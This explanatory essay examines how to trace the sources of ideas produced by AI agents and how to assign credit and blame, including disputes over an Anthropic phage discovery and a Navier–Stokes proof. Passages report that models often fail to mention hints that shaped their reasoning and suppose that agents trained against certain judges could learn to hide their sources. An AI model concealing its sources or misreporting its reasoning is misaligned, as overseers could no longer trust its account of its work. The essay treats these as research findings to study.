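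Mestre was initially concerned that Anthropic had used his information to train later models. Anthropic replied on 27 September that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts.

By 8 October, Mestre had shifted his emphasis. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, he said he couldn't demonstrate that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and wasn't claiming that it had. He still thought information about the work might have reached the model through training, but he found it more plausible that the search had involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

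Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that a preprint of Anthropic's work appeared on 11 October on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. On 16 October, Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reported further statements from Mestre. He said that extensions had given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including Google Drive and Slack messages. He also said that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families. He objected, too, that the agents had received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had prepared.

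### Where the two accounts conflict

Several of these statements are compatible. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier published description, and Mestre agrees that his team hadn't published one. If his dated drafts describe the array and the partner protein, the discovery was not new to the world, although Anthropic may still have been the first to publish it.

An agent may well have been the first in the exchange to mention the array, if the prompt really contained nothing about repeats. The partner protein is a weaker case, because the scientists had told the agents to look for partner genes. Earlier researchers had already found the enzyme, the third part of the claim.

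Whether an idea depended on the agent can also vary by group. Anthropic's team might not have found the array without the one agent that read the DNA. But if Mestre's account is right, the idea had already arisen in Copenhagen without Anthropic's search.

Claude took part in the work on both sides, so "Claude found it" is especially imprecise. The instances that helped Mestre with his drafts were separate from those that searched the database. The searching agents would have had nothing from his conversations in their context unless some system or person had put it there. His conversation history could also show whether he or Claude first mentioned the repeats in his own project.

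The factual disagreement is mostly about whether the sources available to Anthropic's agents already contained the idea, and how closely people directed the search. There are four possible explanations for the match between the two discoveries, and more than one may be true. For example, a prompt could have led the agents to the enzymes, and an agent could then have discovered the array independently.

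| Explanation | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent discovery | a full transcript in which an agent reads the DNA for a stated reason and then describes the repeats | an earlier message or search result that mentions the array | Anthropic |
| guidance by the prompt | instructions or example enzymes that point to jumbo phages or repeats | the complete prompt and all later human messages, without such a hint | Anthropic |
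| leakage through training | Mestre's drafts, or text based on them, in the training data | a complete list of training data without them, or proof that training ended before he shared them | Anthropic for the training data; Mestre for what he shared and when; Google and Slack for what the extensions read |
| shared public data | download records and dated analyses showing that both sides used the same public sources | evidence that the agents took the choice of data from Mestre's unpublished analysis | the public archives, Anthropic and Mestre |

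### How strong the evidence is for each explanation

In Anthropic's account, the agent loaded the DNA, saw the repeats and only then compared them with known systems, which fits independent discovery. To check this, an examiner would need complete records of all 949 sessions counted in the technical report, because another session could have supplied the hint to look at this DNA. Even those records couldn't rule out that the agent recalled the pattern from training. The agent called the DNA "spectacular", but a model can write that whether or not the pattern is new to it.

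If the ten extra runs used the same instructions, the set-up led the agents to this group of enzymes almost every time. That supports Mestre's point that the agents worked on a narrow problem within limits set by experts. But if the prompt had led them just as directly to the array, at least one of those runs should have produced it again, and none did.

The Irish Times notes that Anthropic's report did not give the precise prompts. The five example enzymes also matter, because if one of them came from a jumbo phage, the scientists had pointed the agents much closer to the discovery than if all five came from ordinary bacteria.

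Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out on his lab's blog that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Scripps News reports. Their expertise probably helped them write a good prompt and recognize a promising report, but it isn't evidence that any of them had heard of the jumbotrons. Emails, meeting notes or earlier versions of the prompt, which Anthropic or the authors would hold, could provide that evidence.

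Anthropic's denial of leakage is specific, and the company is in a position to know. But it also has a stake in the answer, and no outsider has published a check of its training data. An examiner would have to ask whether "user transcripts" includes files that Claude read through an extension, such as those on Mestre's Google Drive. Google's and Slack's access logs could show which files the extensions opened and when, but not whether anyone later used the contents for training. The examiner should also ask for the material that Anthropic's own biologists contributed to training, because Anthropic says a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments.

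The ten extra runs count slightly against leakage. A model that had learned from Mestre's drafts that these enzymes come with arrays would have had a reason to look at the neighbouring DNA, and none of the agents did. But ten runs are too few to rule out a memory that the model recalls only occasionally. If each run had a 26% chance of finding the array, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and its report had not been peer reviewed.

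The 90% recognition rate doesn't help us choose between the explanations. A model could recognize the array because repeats are easy to see in a short text, or because it had learned about this array beforehand. The result does weaken one of Mestre's reasons for doubt, that the array is hard to distinguish from random DNA. These models seem to distinguish it easily once they are given the right piece of DNA.

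The use of the same 2022 experiment could be a coincidence, since its data were public. How much the overlap matters depends on how many other datasets would have been suitable. If this was the only public dataset of its kind, anyone who wanted to test the array would probably have used it. If there were fifty equally suitable datasets, two groups choosing at random would pick the same one only 2% of the time. Mestre himself allowed for coincidence and said everyone in the field was doing more or less the same things.

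The 2023 patent filing may be another shared source if its text was public when Anthropic trained the model or ran the search. It covers the enzymes, so it could be the source of a model's information about them. It would explain the array only if it also describes the repeats. If the filing is public, an examiner can check this without either side's cooperation.

Recul points out that outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's evidence. Mestre has reason to keep his documents private because he hasn't published, and Anthropic because its training data are commercially valuable. An examiner whom both trust could read the dated drafts, the full prompts and the transcripts in confidence. If Mestre had registered a hash of his draft in a transparency log a year earlier, he could now prove that this exact text existed then, without having published it.

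The prompt, including the five example enzymes, would be the best record to request first. It is probably short, Anthropic can release it without disclosing its training data, and it is directly relevant to the explanation that Mestre considers more plausible. The records published by mid-October rule out neither independent discovery of the array nor leakage through training.

### The Navier–Stokes complaint

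A similar complaint followed OpenAI's claim, also in September 2026, to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth, or whether quantities such as speed can become infinite. According to The Irish Times, a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI for some time to work towards a solution.

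The mathematician's remark shows that some of his ideas may have passed through OpenAI's systems, but not that the model that produced the proof had learned from them or that the proof contains them. As in the enzyme dispute, only OpenAI can show what it used for training, and the mathematician can show what he typed and when.

Anthropic's agents, however, had an open-ended search, and the idea in dispute was the discovery itself. The Navier–Stokes problem has been famous for decades, so it isn't suspicious for two people to be working on it. The comparison there has to be between particular steps, such as an unusual intermediate result or a new way of estimating how fast the fluid can move. A shared standard technique would be weak evidence, because any specialist might use it, but a shared odd definition or unnecessary detour would be much stronger evidence.

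Readers can check whether a mathematical proof is correct without knowing where its steps came from, so they can do this before the dispute over credit is settled. To settle the dispute, the mathematician would have to identify the steps he recognizes and produce dated conversations that contain them. OpenAI would have to produce the model's training list and the transcript of the run in which the model first wrote those steps.

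## Can the sources of an agent's idea be measured?

Even complete transcripts of the enzyme search would show what the agents had read, but not which part of it led one agent to look at the neighbouring DNA. Researchers have several ways to estimate what shaped an idea, but each covers only some of its possible sources.

| Method | Sources it covers | What it can show | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
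| removal tests | documents retrieved during the task | the idea becomes rarer without a document | anyone who can rerun the agent |
| recorded links | documents retrieved during the task | the agent opened or declared a document | the operator, if the system kept a log |
| influence functions and text matching | training data | a training text affected the model, or has the same wording | whoever holds the training data |
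| comparison with publications | earlier published work | somebody had the idea before | anyone with a good search or an expert |
| the agent's own account | any of these | what the agent states | anyone who can ask it |

### Removing a document and running the agent again

Suppose the header of Maria's gauge file names an upstream dam. To find out whether this mattered, the university can run Analyst many times on the same job, half the time with the original header and half with one that leaves out the dam. It needs many runs because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Readers who don't know which header a run had then mark every output that blames the dip on a dam, in whatever words. With invented counts, the result might be:

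```
dam in the header        120 of 200 runs     60%
no dam in the header      30 of 200 runs     15%
difference                                   45 percentage points

standard error  =  √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200  +  0.15 × 0.85 / 200)  =  0.043
95% interval    =  45 ± 1.96 × 4.3,  or about 37 to 53 points
```

The header clearly made the idea more likely. With only ten runs of each kind, counts of 6 and 2 would give a similar difference of 40 points, but the interval would run from about 1 to 79 points.

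The test can't establish what happened in the one run that Maria published. But the idea turns up in 60% of runs with the original header and only 15% of runs without the dam in the header, so the header made the difference in at least three quarters of the runs that produced the idea with the original header. The model's training is an obvious candidate for explaining the 15%.

A result of zero is harder to interpret. If notes file N-3 also mentions the dam, removing the header may change nothing, because Analyst can still learn about the dam from the notes. The university would have to remove each document alone and then both together. Testing every combination takes four versions of the job for two documents and 256 for eight. The test also requires the same model, which the vendor may have since withdrawn.

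### Scoring the same idea with one paper missing

A method that takes less computation keeps the finished text and measures how the model's predictions of it change when one document is removed. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied this method to machine-learning research in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They used ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model wrote ideas in four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In five conditions, the model received the titles and abstracts of eight papers, selected by a different search strategy in each condition. In a sixth, it received only the topic. Each model wrote 50 ideas per topic in each condition, for a total of 45,000 ideas across 15 topics.

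The papers influenced the models' ideas. In the main comparison, which used four of the models, ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less varied than ideas from the topic alone. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five strategies produced ideas that were 10.2 to 18.1% more varied than those from the topic alone. Average quality and novelty changed little.

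They left out one paper at a time and had the model predict the same text again, word by word, to find out which paper mattered.

```
score of a paper  =  average of JS(p, q) over the words of the text

p    the model's probabilities for the next word, with all eight papers
q    the same probabilities without this paper
```

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if the gauge file's header raised the probability that the next word is "dam" from 10% to 60%, the divergence at that word would be 0.21. This calculation counts all other words as one alternative. Wang and colleagues converted the scores for each part of an idea into shares that add up to 100%.

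In 39.5% of ideas, a single paper had the highest share of all four parts, and in 79.3%, no more than two papers led the four parts between them. Two ideas from the same set had the same leading paper for a given part about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if every paper had an equal chance of leading. Different papers could also lead different parts of the same idea. In a proposal for controlling a text generator, a paper on a safety method called TraceRouter had a 67.6% share of the core idea, while one on a model called LangFlow had a 52.4% share of the motivation.

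These shares are easy to overinterpret. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever one came first in the prompt received 21.7 to 34.5%, depending on the model, while no other position got more than 16.4%. Longer abstracts also scored higher. And because the shares always add up to 100%, some paper will have the largest share even when the idea came entirely from the model's training.

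Unlike a removal test, the method doesn't have the model write a new text. Once Analyst's text contains "upstream dam", the model can predict later mentions of the dam from the text itself, with or without the header, so their scores will be low. The divergence also counts any change in the predictions, including one that makes the text more likely without the paper. Wang and colleagues write that the scores don't establish an idea's scientific origin. The scores correlated at 0.454 with human ratings of how closely each paper was connected to an idea, which is higher than the human raters' correlation with each other, 0.360.

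### Recording the sources while the idea develops

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, built a system that records the steps as they happen. It is called the Creative AI Researcher (CAR). CAR retrieves up to 20 papers on a topic, and a language model extracts entities from them, such as methods, problems, results and limitations, and links these in a graph. An agent then develops an idea using four operations:

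- `bisociate` connects two unlinked entities through a new one.
- `analogize` carries a relation from one pair of entities over to another pair.
- `explore` adds one new entity next to an existing one.
- `elaborate` makes the description of a proposed entity more specific.

Software checks the form of each operation before accepting it. For instance, it rejects a `bisociate` step if the graph already contains the supposedly new entity. With its final proposal, the agent declares which literature entities it built on. If Analyst had worked this way, its trace might include:

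```
bisociate     weekly dip  ->  weekend storage (new)  ->  upstream dam
check         accepted: the ends were not linked, the middle is new
declared      weekly dip; upstream dam; electricity demand by weekday
```

Yu and colleagues audited 1,600 ideas from CAR and simpler versions of it. All but one of the 16,820 entities declared in these ideas appeared in the logs from before the agent submitted its proposal. This is good evidence that the agents didn't invent their sources, but much weaker evidence that they used them, since an agent could declare anything it had come across and still pass. Only 39.8% of the entities that CAR declared with one model, and 35.8% with another, also appeared in an accepted operation, and "electricity demand by weekday" would be among those that didn't.

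Even an entity in an accepted operation may be relevant to the idea without being its source. An agent might think of the dam from memory, find it in the graph afterwards and then write a `bisociate` step. Yu and colleagues state that their traces don't establish that any entity or operation was necessary for the proposal. In one experiment, they shuffled the labels on the graph's links, so that "causes" might become "outperforms", and found no statistically significant change in how novel the judges considered the methods. The relations in the graph may therefore have mattered less than a reader of the trace would assume.

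CAR's design would make testing fairly easy, because the graph stays fixed for each topic. Somebody could delete "upstream dam" from the graph, run the agent 200 times and count how often it still produces the idea. Without a test like this, a recorded link is best read as meaning that the agent had the item and named it.

### Influence functions

Removal tests are impractical for training data, because each one would mean training the model again without the text in question. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a training text z and an output y, the estimate is:

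```
change in L(y) if z is removed   ≈   (1/n) · g(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

L(y)          how badly the model predicts y (its loss)
n             number of training texts
g(y), g(z)    gradients: how the loss on each text changes as each
              of the model's parameters changes
H             matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss
```

A positive result means the model would have assigned y a lower probability if it had not been trained on z. Roughly, this happens when adjusting the model to fit z also makes it fit y better. H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain each parameter.

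The main approximation is to treat the removal as a tiny change to a model that has finished learning. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same water level every day, and its training data are readings of 2, 4, 4 and 10 metres. With half the squared error as the loss, it learns the average, 5. Without the last reading, it would learn 3.33. The formula shifts the parameter by ¼ × (5 − 10), to 3.75, which is in the right direction but not far enough. Large language models violate the formula's assumptions much more badly than this average does.

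H is also too large to compute, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a billion parameters would need 10¹⁸ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues broke H into simplified blocks and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential texts tended to share the output's theme and not just its words. This is encouraging for tracing ideas, although the influence almost vanished when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

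The passages that most influence a model's output can also differ from the passages most relevant to it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced facts stated by an 8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. The text that states the dam hypothesis most clearly may therefore not be the one the model learned it from.

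### Matching text against the training data

OLMoTrace, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2025, finds the longest runs of words in a model's answer that also occur exactly in its training data, then shows the documents containing the most distinctive ones. It searches several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a few seconds. Its developers warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer.

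This works well for quotations and unusual phrases but misses paraphrased ideas. For example, Analyst's hypothesis and the sentence from the hydrologist's invented 2006 paper share only the word "a".

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference rewording makes, in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* They had a model rewrite each of 95 recent AI papers as a new proposal at four levels of disguise, producing 380 proposals. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in each proposal could also appear in the original paper. A check that compares words caught only 85 of the 380, although the collection it searched always included the original.

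Outsiders usually can't use either method on closed models. Influence functions require the model's parameters and training texts, and matching requires the texts, but developers of closed models publish neither. Open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma have public parameters, but their training data are still missing. Ai2 can offer OLMoTrace because it publishes the training data for its OLMo models. For models without published training data, an outsider can search the web for a phrase, but a match shows only that the text was public.

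In late 2026, model developers still did most of the tracing of ideas through training data, and researchers who studied generated ideas tended to design their studies to avoid the need for it. Wang and colleagues used 2025 models for their main comparison and gave them papers from 2026, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They note that a new paper may still contain concepts that were in that data.

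### Looking for the idea in earlier work

Comparing an agent's idea with published work doesn't require access to the model. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and told them to look for existing work that the documents resembled. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to rate how novel such ideas were.

The experts found that 24% of the 50 documents either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. This figure includes only cases that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. With the unconfirmed cases, it rises to 36%. Because the sample is small, the 24% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

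Software did badly at the same job. The plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the cases in a further test, and two language models that had to rely on memory alone identified 1.3% and 32.7% of them.

Human researchers also overlook earlier work. The team behind Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. After one of the study's reviewers asked for a control group, Pruthi and Gupta (2025) told the conference's chairs that they had added an analysis of human-written papers from the PeerRead dataset. The most useful control would give the same experts human proposals, with the authorship hidden and the same instructions. Without that comparison, the 24% figure is a reason to check AI-generated ideas before publication, but it doesn't show that AI systems plagiarize more than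 people do.

Later work has concentrated on automatic checks. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), for example, cites the study as a reason to validate AI-generated claims carefully. PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, has a task on generated plagiarism. Some systems listed in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) combine keyword search with search by meaning.

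The audit by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest numbers. It also uses a removal test, but applies it to the checks. A good check should reject a disguised paper when the original is in the collection and accept it when the original has been removed. It should also accept ideas that researchers later published.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original present (of 380) | Rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
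|---|---|---|---|
| word comparison from AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| check by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov, by Liu and colleagues | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check by Si and colleagues has a perfect score in the first column because it rejects nearly everything. ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four claims, searches earlier papers for similar claims, and has a model rate how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. ClaimNov identified the right original in 366 of its 367 correct rejections.

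ClaimNov's numerical score can understate how much of a claim earlier work covers. It averages the ten or more closest matches, giving each half the weight of the one before. If the 2006 paper covered Analyst's claim completely and nine others were irrelevant, the claim would count as only about 50% covered, even though one complete match is enough to show that an idea isn't new. ClaimNov partly makes up for this by having a stronger model read the individual matches before it gives a verdict.

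The test collections were small, with up to 20 papers for each disguised one, so the audit provides little evidence about finding the right paper among millions. It also covers only AI research, and the model that wrote the disguises also acted as the judge.

Neither the experts nor these checks can tell how an idea reached the agent.

### Asking the agent

The easiest method is to ask Analyst where it got the idea. Wang and colleagues tested such reports by having models name the papers behind each part of an idea. When they asked afterwards, the report included the highest-scoring paper in 77.58% of cases. Because a model that listed all eight source papers would always be right, they also compared each idea with the report for a different idea from the same papers. This mismatched report still included the highest-scoring paper in 52.97% of cases. The reports therefore contain some information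 about the particular idea, but much less than the first figure alone would suggest.

In one case, the score and the model's report disagreed about the sources of a proposed method based on the Indra representation. The paper that introduced this representation had 82.73% of the score for that part of the idea, but the model named three other papers, on image generation and visual reasoning, as its sources. The score is more believable here because the proposal's title included the words "Indra Representation Hypothesis". Usually there is no such clue, and neither measure is a ground truth for the other.

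Experiments on stated reasoning give similar results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. They then selected cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer, which meant the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date, but the design is good for testing an agent's reports of its sources. A tester could add a mention of a dam to one file, confirm with a removal test that it matters, and count how often Analyst names that file as a source.

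Agents may also have an incentive to leave out sources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a language model judge that treated an idea's own citations as evidence against its originality. It preferred bolder claims from a system that could not check the literature. A developer who trained agents to score well with such a judge could unintentionally teach them to hide their sources.

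### What the methods would find about the dam

Suppose the gauge file's header names the dam, notes file N-3 doesn't, and the training data of model-4.2 included the 2006 paper.

The removal test would give the university its best evidence about the header, because the idea appears in 60% of runs with the header and 15% without it. The university could also shuffle the dates of the readings and run Analyst again. If Analyst still attributed a weekly dip to a dam when the dip was no longer in the data, it hadn't got the dip from the readings. Scoring the fixed text would be quicker, but the university would need word probabilities for that text from the vendor, which might not provide them. A CAR-style log would confirm that Analyst had read the header and named it.

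Only the vendor could look for the 2006 paper's influence on the model. Although the paper was in the training data, its score could be near zero if hundreds of other texts explain that power dams hold back water at weekends, because removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Text matching would probably miss the paper and return unrelated pages that contain a phrase like "upstream dam releases water".

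A search by claim could find the paper if the collection included it, but it couldn't show that Analyst got the idea from the paper. In 30 runs, Analyst produced the idea even though the header didn't mention the dam, so those runs are the best place to look for an effect of training.

If somebody asked Analyst, it would probably name the header, and the removal test would support that answer. The university could then add these lines to its record of the idea:

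```
gauge file header    with dam: idea in 120 of 200 runs
                     without:  idea in 30 of 200 runs
notes file N-3       read; does not mention a dam
earlier statement    paper of 2006, same claim in other words
training data        not checked; vendor holds the list
agent's account      names the header; not proof by itself
```

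## What do the records settle about credit and blame?

The university's record of the dam hypothesis now lists where the idea probably came from. Maria still has to decide whose names go on her paper, and if the invented correction causes damage, somebody has to decide who is to blame. The record isn't enough for either decision, because each also needs a rule about which facts count.

### The argument for explicit provenance

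In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim about blame: that explicit provenance is the only viable basis for making responsibility something people can calculate and act on. By explicit provenance they mean records that measure each party's contribution to a harm, let an investigator trace it through the run, and appear early enough for someone to step in.

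Hu and colleagues start from harms that arise only when components are combined. A company may give its agent three add-ons that each passed a safety review, and the agent may combine them in a way that breaks the law. Each developer can truthfully reply that its own part was sound. Hu and colleagues add that testing combinations benefits everyone in an open marketplace but costs the tester money, so developers have no reason to do it unless somebody requires it.

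They define a party's causal contribution as follows.

```
κ(p)  =  Pr[harm | the run as it happened]
         − Pr[harm | the same run without p's decisions]
```

Here p is a person or an organization, never an AI agent. A list assigns each model, tool and agent to the party that developed, deployed or maintains it. To get the probability of the harm without p's decisions, an investigator removes or neutralizes those decisions and leaves everything else as it was, where that makes sense. If the harm had a probability of 0.9 in the actual run and 0.3 without the university's decisions, the university's κ is the difference, 0.6.

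Each party then gets a share of responsibility between 0 and 1, under these conditions:

- The share is proportional to κ, but only for harms that the party could have foreseen. The test is what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated, so poor documentation is no excuse.
- A party that contributed to a foreseeable harm can't have a share of zero, however complicated the system is.
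- All the shares add up to 1. Whatever the parties don't bear is residual institutional responsibility. It falls on the bodies that could have closed the gap, for instance through certification, monitoring or compensation, and failed to.

These conditions fix the ratio between the parties' shares but not the total of those shares. Suppose the university's κ is 0.6 and the model vendor's is 0.2. Shares of 75% and 25% satisfy every condition, and so do shares of 60% and 20%, which leave 20% for institutions. Somebody still has to decide how much the institutions bear.

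### Two errors that are each enough

Blame is harder to assign when either of two errors would have caused the harm by itself. Suppose a town closes a riverside road when the reported water level reaches 3.00 metres. One night the true level is 3.10 metres. Analyst, which the university runs, subtracts an invented correction of 20 centimetres. Calibrator, the water agency's agent, subtracts another 20 centimetres for a sensor fault that doesn't exist. The town receives a level of 2.70 metres, so it leaves the road open, and the flood wrecks a car.

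The table shows what the town would have done in each situation, and then repeats the case with smaller errors.

| Each agent subtracts | Both errors | One error only | No error | κ of each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 2.70 m, road open | 2.90 m, road open | 3.10 m, road closed | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 6 cm | 2.98 m, road open | 3.04 m, road closed | 3.10 m, road closed | 1 − 0 = 1 |

With the large errors, removing either one changes nothing, so the university and the agency both score zero. The rule against shares of zero doesn't apply, because it covers only parties whose κ is above zero. All the responsibility becomes residual and falls to institutions. With the small errors, both parties score 1 and have equal shares. If nothing is left for institutions, each party would bear half the blame for the small errors and none for the large ones.

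Hu and colleagues don't discuss cases like this one. Their definition could still give a sensible answer if, say, a national regulator should have required a cross-check of the readings. If no institution had the power to require one, nobody meets the definition, and the car's owner is left with the outcome they set out to prevent, in which two parties each point to the other's error.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

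The Shapley value is another way to divide a joint result. An investigator adds the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the outcome.

```
order                       university adds    agency adds
Analyst, then Calibrator          1                 0
Calibrator, then Analyst          0                 1
average                          1/2               1/2
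```

The university and the agency now get half each, including in the version with small errors. This is much more reasonable than two zeros, but it depends on some assumptions.

The investigator has to know what would have happened under every combination of errors, and with ten parties there are 1,024 combinations. If both agents used scripts, the investigator can set a deduction to zero and recalculate the level in seconds. If a language model chose the deductions, the investigator has to run each combination many times.

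The method also gives every order equal weight, although Calibrator may have acted last and had the better chance to notice that the level looked wrong. The shares also depend on how many parties are involved. If a third company's agent had made the same 20-centimetre error, each party's share would drop to a third, so an organization could reduce its share by spreading risky work over several contractors.

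The choice of parties matters even more. If the town had a duty to check the reported level against a camera and didn't, the harm required both that omission and at least one of the two deductions.

| Party | κ | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| university | 0 | 1/6 |
| water agency | 0 | 1/6 |
| town | 1 | 2/3 |

The town completes the harm in four of the six possible orders, and each of the other two parties does so in one, so the Shapley method assigns the town two thirds of the blame. It assigns the town none if the investigator doesn't think to include it. Under κ, the town would bear all the blame, and the two parties that falsified the level would bear none. Neither calculation accounts for whether inventing a correction is worse than forgetting to look at a camera.

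Shapley shares are therefore a better starting point than κ when errors overlap, as long as the investigator publishes the list of parties and the combinations used to calculate the shares.

### What the experiment measured

Hu and colleagues support their claim with an experiment they describe as preliminary. They used logs of agents working on four benchmarks, including WebArena, where agents operate websites, and TAU2Bench, where they serve customers. Software put every step into one format, with fields such as the action, the tool and the result. A trained component then reduced each step to a symbol, and a monitor computed a risk score from the symbols after every step. Some monitors were neural networks, and others were finite-state machines, which move between a limited number of states that a person can inspect.

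All the trained monitors beat random scoring by a wide margin, and the new designs also beat a language model that judged the runs without special training. On WebArena, the risk was 0.518 in a state the paper labels "repetitive click loop" and 0.038 in one labelled "task-specific search". An operator could use such scores to decide which runs to pause.

Hu and colleagues say the warnings come early enough for somebody to intervene. But they label a moment dangerous only if the run failed and fewer than a fixed number of steps remained, so a monitor that raised the alarm at the start of a long failing run would score worse for it. They also report no test in which somebody stopped a run and the result improved. They predicted task failure, which may not harm anyone.

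κ is the difference between the probability of failure in a run as it is and the probability in the same run without a given party's decisions. The monitors estimate only the first, so they can predict a failure but don't measure who contributed to it.

In one of the warning states on TAU2Bench, the agent repeatedly looks up customer details, which Hu and colleagues interpret as difficulty in resolving the request. The lookups are a good predictor of failure, but they are a symptom. If Analyst kept rereading a damaged gauge file before its runs failed, a warning would be justified, but forbidding Analyst to reread it wouldn't repair the file.

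The researchers also relied on their own interpretation to get from a warning to a responsible party. They attribute a state called "misaligned search query" to a skill developer who failed to set limits on searches. Their example is an agent typing "CMU" into a search box. But the model might have misunderstood the task, or the user might have described it badly. To find out, someone would have to change one of these factors and rerun the task many times, as in the test with the gauge file's header. Hu and colleagues mention replays and controlled removals as ways to approximate κ, but their experiment used neither.

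### Objections about cost and values

Hu and colleagues answer two objections. One is that keeping such records costs money, favours large companies and delays useful products. They reply that agents spread slowly because people don't trust them, so records that build trust would speed up adoption. They cite research on autonomous vehicles and say that cities that put safety and transparency first deployed the vehicles faster.

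This reply is weak. The research on vehicles concerns public trust in general, so it doesn't show that provenance records would produce that trust. The paper also cites a PwC survey in which 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents, which suggests that many buyers don't wait for such records. The reply doesn't address the burden on small companies either. One of the paper's conditions for deployment is testing every combination of components that could run together, which could mean more than a million combinations for an agent with 20 add-ons.

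The other objection is that people with different values will never agree on how to divide responsibility. Hu and colleagues split each party's responsibility into dimensions such as law and professional practice, and give each dimension a weight. With invented numbers, the weights could reverse the result:

| Party | Law | Practice | Share with equal weights | Share with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
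|---|---|---|---|---|
| university | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| model vendor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Hu and colleagues reply that their method leaves the weights to the people who govern each field, who choose and record them so that others can see the disagreement and contest it. This is a better reply than the one about cost, particularly because they want the weights set before deployment, when nobody knows whom the weights will favour. But recording the weights doesn't make them fair. A large vendor could put the weights it prefers into a contract that a small university has to accept.

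A more basic objection to the word "requires" in the paper's title is that somebody can answer for a result without explicit provenance. Hu and colleagues write that their method can always identify the responsible parties from the list of who maintains what, even without full provenance. The operator of a dangerous machine can likewise agree in advance to pay for any damage, whatever the cause, and the rules on scientific authorship also work without explicit provenance. Explicit provenance is necessary for dividing blame according to what each party contributed.

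### Patents and conception

The rules on credit are older than the rules on blame for agents, and the US rules on credit have recently been tested against AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced the office's earlier guidance and applies the same standard to every invention, whether or not anyone used AI. Only natural persons can be inventors. If an application lists an AI system as an inventor, examiners should reject all the application's claims, which are the numbered statements of what the patent would cover.

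Inventorship under US patent law depends on conception. Courts hold that conception takes place "in the mind of the inventor", who must have a firm and lasting idea of the whole invention in working form. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The inventor must know every feature of the claimed invention, so that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build it without extensive research.

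The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepts that AI systems may generate ideas, because inventors have always been allowed to use ideas from books and other people. Suppose Maria wants to patent a flood alarm that allows for the water the dam holds back at weekends. She can be its inventor if she designed the alarm and Analyst suggested only that a dam causes the dip.

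The position is less clear if she asked for "a better flood alarm" and Analyst returned a complete design. She had only a goal when she wrote the request. After studying the design, she may know every feature of it, but she didn't work any of them out. The guidance doesn't specify whether understanding a complete design produced by a program counts as forming the idea in one's own mind. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) advises businesses that neither prompting an AI system nor accepting its output settles the question.

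A log can show that Analyst wrote the first recorded description of the alarm, but it can't rule out that Maria thought of the alarm in the bath the night before. A description in her folder doesn't prove that she understood it either, since she may have pasted it there. The USPTO deals with this by asking whether the inventor can describe the invention in detail, because without a detailed description she can't prove later that she had the complete idea. Dated sketches from before Analyst's run would help Maria most, especially if she had registered their hashes in a transparency log.

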